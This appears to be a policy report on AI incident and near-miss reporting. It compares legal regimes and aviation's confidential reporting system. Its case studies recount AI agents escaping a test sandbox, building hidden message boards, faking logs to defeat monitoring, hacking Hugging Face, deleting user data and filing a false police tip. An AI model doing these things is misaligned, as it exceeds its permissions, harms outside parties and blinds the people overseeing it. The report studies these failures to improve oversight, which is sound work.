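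A button would be little use to the hospital's doctor, who learned of the mistake five months later. Her report needs to identify the film and the version of the reader, and to give the reader's confidence, the threshold at the time and the eventual diagnosis. She knows only the diagnosis, so the hospital needs to have kept the rest. If the system is an agent, investigators also need a record of its actions and any changes to its permissions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that operators may not have all of this, partly because storing users' conversations raises privacy problems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve.

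California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires a developer that releases such a model to publish a way for people to contact it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. This is useful, but a developer might be able to comply without reading the messages it receives.

### Disclosure by outside researchers

Software security has a well-tried routine for outsiders who find a flaw. They report it privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish their findings. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

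That flaw resembled an ordinary security hole because it leaked private data, but many AI flaws don't look like security holes. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers who find such flaws often have nowhere suitable to report them. They proposed a standard report form, and disclosure programmes that accept more than security holes and protect researchers who act in good faith. They also proposed a shared centre to pass each report to every company affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

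A standard form also has to state how often the failure occurred and in how many attempts. A software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a model may misbehave in only some attempts. If a prompt produces dangerous advice 3% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97²⁰) and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The developer would need about 100 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

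Some AI companies now pay for reports of certain model failures. OpenAI's reward programme for reported bugs, which began in 2023, excluded reports that concerned only what a model wrote. Anthropic has since paid researchers for methods that defeat its safeguards across many topics. In October 2025, Google opened a separate programme that pays up to $30,000 for attacks that make its AI products leak data or take harmful actions, but it tells people who find harmful content to use the feedback button instead. Paying for attacks but not for harmful content makes sense for a company that wants to pay only for clear-cut findings, but it leaves no good channel for reporting flaws that are neither attacks nor offensive remarks, such as an assistant that regularly gives wrong drug doses in Portuguese.

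Researchers can also find failures that no programme invited them to look for. In 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents had made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything, so without the researchers the public might have waited much longer to learn of it. The researchers could find this failure only because the agents wrote on a public website, and outsiders cannot see what agents do inside a company's own network.

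### Public databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which collects alleged harms and near harms involving AI. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead gathers incidents automatically from news reports.

One entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. The entry classifies the event as an incident because the harm had already happened and GPT-5.6 Sol played a pivotal part in it. An AI model wrote both this explanation and the summary. A user who has lost files can learn from the entry that others have too, but it would not help an engineer much, because news reports rarely include the logs or the model's instructions.

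Most database entries start from press reports, so the databases record dramatic failures better than common ones. A wrongly cleared X-ray at one hospital, for example, would probably never appear. The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC include events that nearly or potentially caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

Incidents in AI failure databases are hard to count. One faulty calculation in Robodebt affected about 433,000 people, and a database could reasonably count that as one incident or as one per person. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, along with whether a repeated failure is a new incident. A rising number of entries could mean that AI fails more often, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. The databases are useful for finding examples of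 failures but unreliable for estimating how often AI fails.

### What the law requires

Legal definitions are mostly narrower because they create duties. The table compares six sets of rules, simplifying the triggers.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority |
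| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
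| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US crash reports for automated driving and driver assistance | System in use within 30 seconds of a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or an injured road user such as a cyclist | 5 days | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |
| US medical-device reports by manufacturers | Device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

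*Article 73* has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. Like Article 86, it therefore depends on rules that start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission published draft guidance and a report template for consultation in September 2025. The draft included indirect harm, such as when an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, which is similar to the case of the woman with the tumour. However, medical devices have separate reporting rules in the EU, so under Article 73 their makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

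The voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet a binding duty in Article 55 of the Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to TNW, it can also fine them for providing incomplete information.

New York's lawmakers at first defined incidents in terms of very large harms, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version of the legislation uses California's definition instead.

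The medical device system, the oldest in the table, has the broadest reporting requirement for events that caused no harm. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must still report it if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Under the AI Act, an event that causes no harm does not count as a serious incident. California covers some harmless events, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in doing so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

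Every deadline starts when the company learns of the event or establishes what happened, so the deadlines give it no legal reason to look harder for failures. The rules differ in what counts as learning of an event. Under the FDA's rules, the 30-day period starts when any employee of the manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event. NHTSA counts information from any source, including a customer's complaint or a news story. These broad definitions stop a company from arguing that its managers had not heard what its staff knew.

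Regulators also differ in how much they publish of the reports they receive. The FDA and NHTSA publish much of what they receive, so other manufacturers and researchers can use it. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, as LexBlog notes, although the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more frankly, but it also means that developers elsewhere will learn little from a report until long after the event, if at all.

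The governor of California had commissioned advice on these choices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, and pointed out that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers. It also advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit a clear goal and to revise them as the technology changes. California's threshold was tested in the summer of 2026, within months of the law taking effect.

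### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show how information about a failure can exist inside a company without reaching the people who need it.

The agents had no legitimate way to reach the internet or each other. On 12 May, during training, one left a note for other agents in the software that supplied their code packages, and this became an unofficial message board. On 26 May, an agent used the same software to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May.

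On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the package software and caused it to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the message board. The response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance, so OpenAI resumed the tests.

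By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt the board and regained access to the internet. They began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

The monitors had worked at least partly, and a person had noticed the problem about six weeks before the break-in, but the information was lost between teams. If the FDA's rule about employees had applied and such an event had been reportable, the reporting period would have begun in late May.

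OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason: the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad. The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks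 like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a regulator could reasonably decide that the breach did not meet that requirement. But the statements Mission Local quotes do not discuss the clause, so the next developer in this position has little guidance.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, GovAI reports, but it is less clear whether it had to. TNW explains that the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, was also involved and copied some private test data from Hugging Face, so the EU could at least argue that the duties applied.

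The same uncertainty applies to the German wiki. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the standard of no undue delay. TNW points out that an incident with no theft and no measurable harm does not clearly fit any of the code's deadlines.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. That may be true, but OpenAI's motives have little bearing on whether the threshold is right. If lawmakers want to hear about failures like this one, they could add a reporting trigger that does not depend on injury, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to incidents in training,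 testing and internal use, which would also remove the argument over whether a model had reached the market.

### The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach

One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip did no known damage, but it is a good case for studying delay because the police published the dates. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model submitted the form on 18 July 2026, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October.

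Anthropic discovered the event 72 days after it happened and gave notice nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. But even if a rule like California's had covered the event, Anthropic would have met its deadline of 15 days from discovery. A shorter deadline could have cut at most nine of the 81 days. To cut the rest, Anthropic would have had to check its transcripts sooner.

The police could not have detected the failure. The model had left the form's name and contact fields empty, and the spam filter discarded the tip (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). If the tip had reached a detective, nothing in it would have shown that a machine wrote it. GovAI's proposal for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer would help. If agents had to identify themselves when they contact a website, the site's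 owner could report the problem within hours.

Anthropic's instructions were also incomplete. According to the company's account, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but did not ban sending ordinary forms. A failure report containing only "model disobeyed instructions" would have led engineers away from this gap.

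On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models and to address those incidents. This duty would fill a gap, because most of the rules in the table require reports to an authority, which may take time to inform the victim. Ghaffary's article gives no deadline for these notices.

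In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

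Without knowing when OpenAI discovered the breach, nobody can tell how much of the three months it spent detecting the breach and how much it spent deciding to tell the Australians. OpenAI needs better monitoring if it discovered the breach late, but if it discovered it early, a deadline for notifying the victim would have helped a great deal. Incident reports should therefore always give the dates when the event happened, when an employee first noticed a sign of it, and when the company told the people affected.

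### How much goes unreported

Nobody knows what share of AI failures reaches a developer or an authority, but older reporting systems suggest it is small. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress made hospital reports mandatory in 1990, so the figure is out of date, but it still serves as a warning that voluntary reporting can miss most failures.

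Reporting duties have not been enough for AI medical devices. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues studied the reports on about 950 devices with AI functions in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), and concluded that the FDA's reporting system is insufficient for judging their safety. The FDA built the system around events such as a broken part or an injured patient. An AI that reads scans and slowly gets worse after a hospital changes scanners may never cause an event that anybody would think to report.

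Cars can send crash data to their manufacturers automatically, but coverage is uneven. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Other manufacturers collect less data and may learn of a crash only from a customer, so a company with better-connected cars can appear to have more crashes. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from its public files as confidential business information: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). As a result, outside researchers often cannot tell whether a crash happened because the component failed within its limits or because the guard let it run outside them.

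The clearest recent figures for AI agents come from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If this is right, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents OpenAI had counted. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the attorney general also accused OpenAI of giving too little detail about dozens of incidents. The state is suing under its general law against unfair business practices, and published summaries of the case include no claim that OpenAI broke the reporting rules of SB 53.

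A thorough search can reveal much more than voluntary reports. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to review the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. It eventually found the three break-ins caused by the misconfigured test environment, the earliest from April. Random sampling works well for estimating the error rate of benefit decisions, but it would probably have missed these break-ins. If each had occurred in a single run, a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

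Where a full search is too expensive, two incomplete sources can give a rough estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose hospitals have sent the maker of an X-ray reader 60 reports of missed abnormalities. Radiologists then reread a random sample of cleared films and find 100 misses, 12 of which the hospitals had reported. The hospitals seem to report about 12% of misses, so the true total is probably around 60 ÷ 0.12, or 500. This assumes that the misses radiologists find are no more likely than others to have been reported. In practice, hospitals and radiologists both notice obvious tumours more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of 500 too low.

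Comparisons between companies are the least reliable use of these numbers. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and Meta has since disclosed an incident of unauthorised access. The other companies may have safer models, may run fewer risky tests or may not have looked. In a reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This does not excuse how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June, but if a company's own disclosures become the main evidence against it, its competitors have a reason to search less thoroughly for similar incidents.

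## Near-miss reports and protection for those who make them

Most laws on reporting AI failures apply only after somebody has suffered harm. Suppose the hospital clerk who filed a child's X-ray under the mother's record notices the mistake an hour later, before any doctor has acted on the reader's "normal" result. The clerk moves the film to the right record and a radiologist reads it. The child is fine, and no law requires anyone to report the mistake. But the hospital could learn from it that one filing error can get a film past the age check.

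A near miss like this shows which safeguard held as well as which one failed. An accident investigation reveals much less about the safeguards that usually work. Here the age check failed, and the clerk caught the error on a second look. The hospital could make a second look part of the procedure or, if it decides the catch was luck, have software compare the name on each film with the record.

Near misses also provide far more evidence than harmful events do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that investigated only the major cases would ignore about 99% of its reports. The paper also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

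### Whether near misses predict accidents

In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the harmless events at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found different numbers but a similar shape.

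Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, searched for Heinrich's original records and could not find them, so nobody can check how Heinrich counted. A more serious objection is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled with fuel. The review panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with overfilling a tower.

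Airline data also fit the triangle badly. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths, and if anything had a lower one. This may be because careful airlines record more of their incidents.

The best argument for near-miss reporting is that near misses and accidents share causes, which doesn't require a fixed ratio between them. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this on British railways in 2004. They compared near misses, events that caused damage and events that caused injury or death, and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency. This is moderately good evidence for railways, although a study with too few cases can miss a real difference.

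The hospital illustrates how the two ideas differ. Suppose that in one year it records 300 near misses in which someone notices that a report has gone to the wrong patient's file, and one patient is harmed because nobody notices. It also records 10 near misses in which the reader overlooks a tumour but a suspicious doctor orders a scan anyway, while 10 other patients are harmed because their doctors trust the report. If better labelling then cuts the filing errors by two-thirds, near misses fall from 310 to 110, but the number of patients harmed falls only from 11 to about 10.

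If the last safeguard fails with probability *q*, the hospital should expect *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) accidents for every near miss. For the filing errors, *q* is 1 in 301. For the tumours it is one half, so ten near misses of that type are a much more urgent warning than 300 filing errors. The total number of near misses is a poor forecast of accidents because it mixes the two types. If a manager sets a target for lowering it, staff have a reason to stop reporting. The hospital can still learn a great deal from the causes of near misses.

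### How the US aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

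The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme that became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Most proposals for reporting AI near misses start from this model. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles a report.

Anyone involved in aviation can report an unsafe event or a hazardous situation, online or on paper. The system received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent nearly half, flight attendants sent 2,022 and mechanics sent 289.

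*An independent recipient.* The FAA started the programme in May 1975 and handed over the job of receiving reports to NASA in April 1976. Pilots may be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it can suspend their licences. NASA has no such power, although the FAA still pays for the system.

Two analysts, both experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.

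*Removal of identities.* NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter. It returns the top strip of the form, which has the name and date stamp, to the reporter and destroys the original report. After that, NASA has nothing that identifies the reporter, even if somebody demands a name.

*Limited immunity.* FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for accidents and criminal acts, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association, explains. The FAA may still learn of a mistake in another way, such as from radar. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

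- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of the last condition.

*Analysis and alerts.* Analysts code the most useful reports and add them to a public database. An undated and fairly old InvestigateWest article quotes Linda Connell, then the system's director, as saying that they could fully process only 20% of reports. If a report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible, but cannot order it to act. NASA sent 35 alerts in June 2026, about one for every 340 reports.

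The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000, for a total of more than 2.3 million. American airline travel became much safer over the same 50 years, so the increase probably has more to do with easier reporting and greater trust than with greater danger.

### Evidence that the reports change practice

The clearest evidence that near-miss reports help is the small repairs that follow them. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a closed area, because pilots could miss it in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and set a date for correcting them.

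In an anniversary newsletter, NASA also says that the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and that it was key to developing modern training in crew teamwork. NASA notes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. NASA's briefing lists successful alerts but not the share of alerts that led to a change.

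Some hazards persist despite repeated reports. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller describes small aircraft crossing the path of jets on their approach to Teterboro, near New York, and writes that controllers have been "screaming about this for years". NASA does not verify the reports, but this one shows at least that a controller had lost faith in the usual channels. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and four months before the second, a captain used the reporting system to complain that pilots were flying the aircraft without adequate training or full documentation of its systems. The reporting system is good at revealing hazards, but fixing them depends on the organisation that receives the alert.

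### Design choices in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their main finding is that a reporting system can serve learning or accountability, but rarely both, because the two goals require opposite design choices. The table contrasts the aviation system with a typical mandatory one.

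| Choice | Aviation system | Typical mandatory system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports | Individual staff | Companies |
| Who receives reports | An agency that cannot punish | A regulator |
| Events covered | Near misses and hazards | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Why people report | Protection from penalties | Penalties for silence |
| Reporter's identity | Removed | Known to the regulator |
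| What follows | Alerts and a public database | Investigations and sometimes fines |

An industry that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems, as aviation has. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may have reasons not to seek out reports, because receiving many could make its work look bad.

They also found that information about failures often sits with many different people. Reports about pesticides come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres, among others. AI probably resembles pesticides more than aviation here, since a fault in one model can affect a clinic, a bank and a school that have no reason to talk to each other. Duplicate reporting requirements are also a danger. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements between them, which makes it hard to combine the data.

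Copying the aviation system does not guarantee the same success. NASA also runs a confidential system for the railways and presents it as an example of the model spreading. But Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some later withdrew because they found it ineffective. NASA is the neutral recipient of reports in both systems, so neutrality alone was not enough. In aviation, the FAA involved the industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which are rare in AI companies. AI developers also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators might need.

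### Why people do not report

Dobbe lists unclear forms, a lack of follow-up and fear of blame as obstacles to reporting. These probably affect near misses most, because it is easy to say nothing about them. In the hospital, the clerk has already corrected the record. If the form takes twenty minutes and goes to the manager who decides on the clerk's next contract, the sensible choice is not to report the near miss.

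Fear is probably the hardest barrier to remove. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law kept those reports out of court. The physicians were predicting their own behavior, so the real effect could be smaller.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues in *Just Culture* that people should feel safe telling those who can improve things about what went wrong, and that organisations should spend money on improvements instead of on defending themselves from liability. A just culture still separates honest mistakes from unacceptable conduct, though managers sometimes take it to mean that nobody is ever responsible. The aviation waiver draws this line by excluding deliberate violations and crimes.

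Dekker is concerned with who draws the line and how. As Dobbe summarises it, an organisation first designs a process for judging risky acts. The process should be separate from performance reviews, make clear how people reach their judgements and allow appeals. The organisation then chooses who takes part, including people who know the work first-hand. Finally, it settles who makes that choice, so that managers do not simply appoint a friendly panel. In the hospital, another clerk could tell the panel that the software lists mother and child next to each other under the same surname, which a manager might never have noticed.

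A just culture among pilots does not protect passengers from decisions made elsewhere in the industry. Dobbe points out that the 737 MAX came from an industry famous for its safety culture, but blames Boeing's own culture for the unsafe design.

### Near misses by AI agents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) officially defined near misses by AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

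A *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The table applies these definitions to an agent that is supposed to fill in a practice form.

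| What happens when the practice form fails to load | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the problem and stops | Neither |
| The agent tries to open the real government site, and a network filter blocks it | Probably a control near miss |
| The agent submits the real form | Control incident |
| The agent submits the real form because an attacker's hidden text told it to | Not a control incident, though possibly a cybersecurity incident |

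The definition of a control incident does not require harm, and it covers breaches of both implicit and explicit policies. It could therefore cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, although Anthropic's instructions did not ban ordinary forms. It would probably also cover the message board that OpenAI's agents built weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. California's law did not require a report even of the break-in.

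This breadth makes near misses harder to define. A blocked request may show that the filter works, or that the agent's request will get through as soon as somebody misconfigures the filter. If one in 200 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had included a blocked request, the company would have had about 700 possible near misses to examine. The agencies advise companies to set severity scores for near misses as well as incidents, but list the scoring itself as future work.

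*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article, argues that companies using AI should treat near misses as data about how well the whole arrangement is working, rather than as isolated anecdotes. It recommends simple reporting channels and protection for people who raise concerns. The recommendation is based on experience in older industries, since AI has hardly any near-miss programmes to study.

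### Where reports of AI near misses can go

The largest laboratories already have a private channel for sharing information about frontier models, under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the parties. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The details of how it works in practice are unclear.

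An agent that nearly leaves its test environment does not clearly fit any of these categories, although the flaws category could be stretched to include it. Companies use the forum's channel to share information with each other, while NASA publishes what it learns from individuals in the aviation system. A small developer or university whose own agent had nearly escaped would not learn of the laboratories' similar experience unless the laboratories published it.

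In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger duties to report. This fits Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from accountability, because engineers would share less if every message could start a legal deadline. But the forum's advice is safe only if a separate reporting duty covers serious events. Otherwise a company could treat sharing with its competitors as a substitute for telling the authorities.

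Hospitals have a more open channel. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced in August that its Problem Reporting Network would accept reports of suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. The network is free and confidential, and has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which addresses the lack of follow-up. If they find a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The invented hospital's doctor could have reported to the network if she had distrusted the reader and ordered the scan at once. But ECRI cannot waive penalties as the FAA can.

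ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how often AI fails in hospitals, but the share who were unsure is worrying, since people who cannot tell whether an output was wrong will not report it.

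Few countries have an established channel for reporting near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, compared with 16 for detecting and monitoring risks. The assessment scores incident reporting and near misses together, so fewer than six may share near misses. The assessment also predates the American definitions.

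### Whether near-miss reports should be mandatory

GovAI recommended that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and require independent investigation of the serious ones. Developers would also have to plan repairs, with checks that they carry them out. GovAI also proposed trials of a *safe harbour* for developers who report early and candidly. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from penalties if they meet set conditions.

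A rival proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similarly serious events, but leave near-miss reporting voluntary. This is closer to practice elsewhere, since Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems are usually voluntary. They also found that researchers agree such self-reports should not lead to punishment.

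Voluntary reporting makes sense for individuals, because nobody could prove that a hospital clerk, for example, had noticed a mistake and not reported it. It makes less sense for a handful of laboratories whose software logs everything their agents do, since an inspector could compare a sample of logs with the reports. The FDA's test for reporting device malfunctions depends on what would be likely to happen if the malfunction recurred. A similar test for AI agents, based on what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, would exclude most of the trivial blocked requests.

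GovAI's proposal therefore looks workable for the largest developers if it comes with the safe harbour. Without that protection, California's use of OpenAI's own incident count in its lawsuit would give developers a reason not to look for near misses.

### Safe harbour and liability

The US government has changed its approach within weeks. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process.

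In November, officials in the same task force urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg report retold by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The source was an unnamed official, and the exact terms are not public. The request differs from the aviation waiver in several important ways.

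| | Aviation waiver | Task force's request |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Individual pilots and other staff | AI companies |
| Events covered | Inadvertent violations without an accident or a crime | Serious cybersecurity incidents |
| What it limits | FAA fines and suspensions | Liability for the incidents; scope unclear |
| When it ends | Unavailable for five years after an FAA finding | After 12 months, unless extended |

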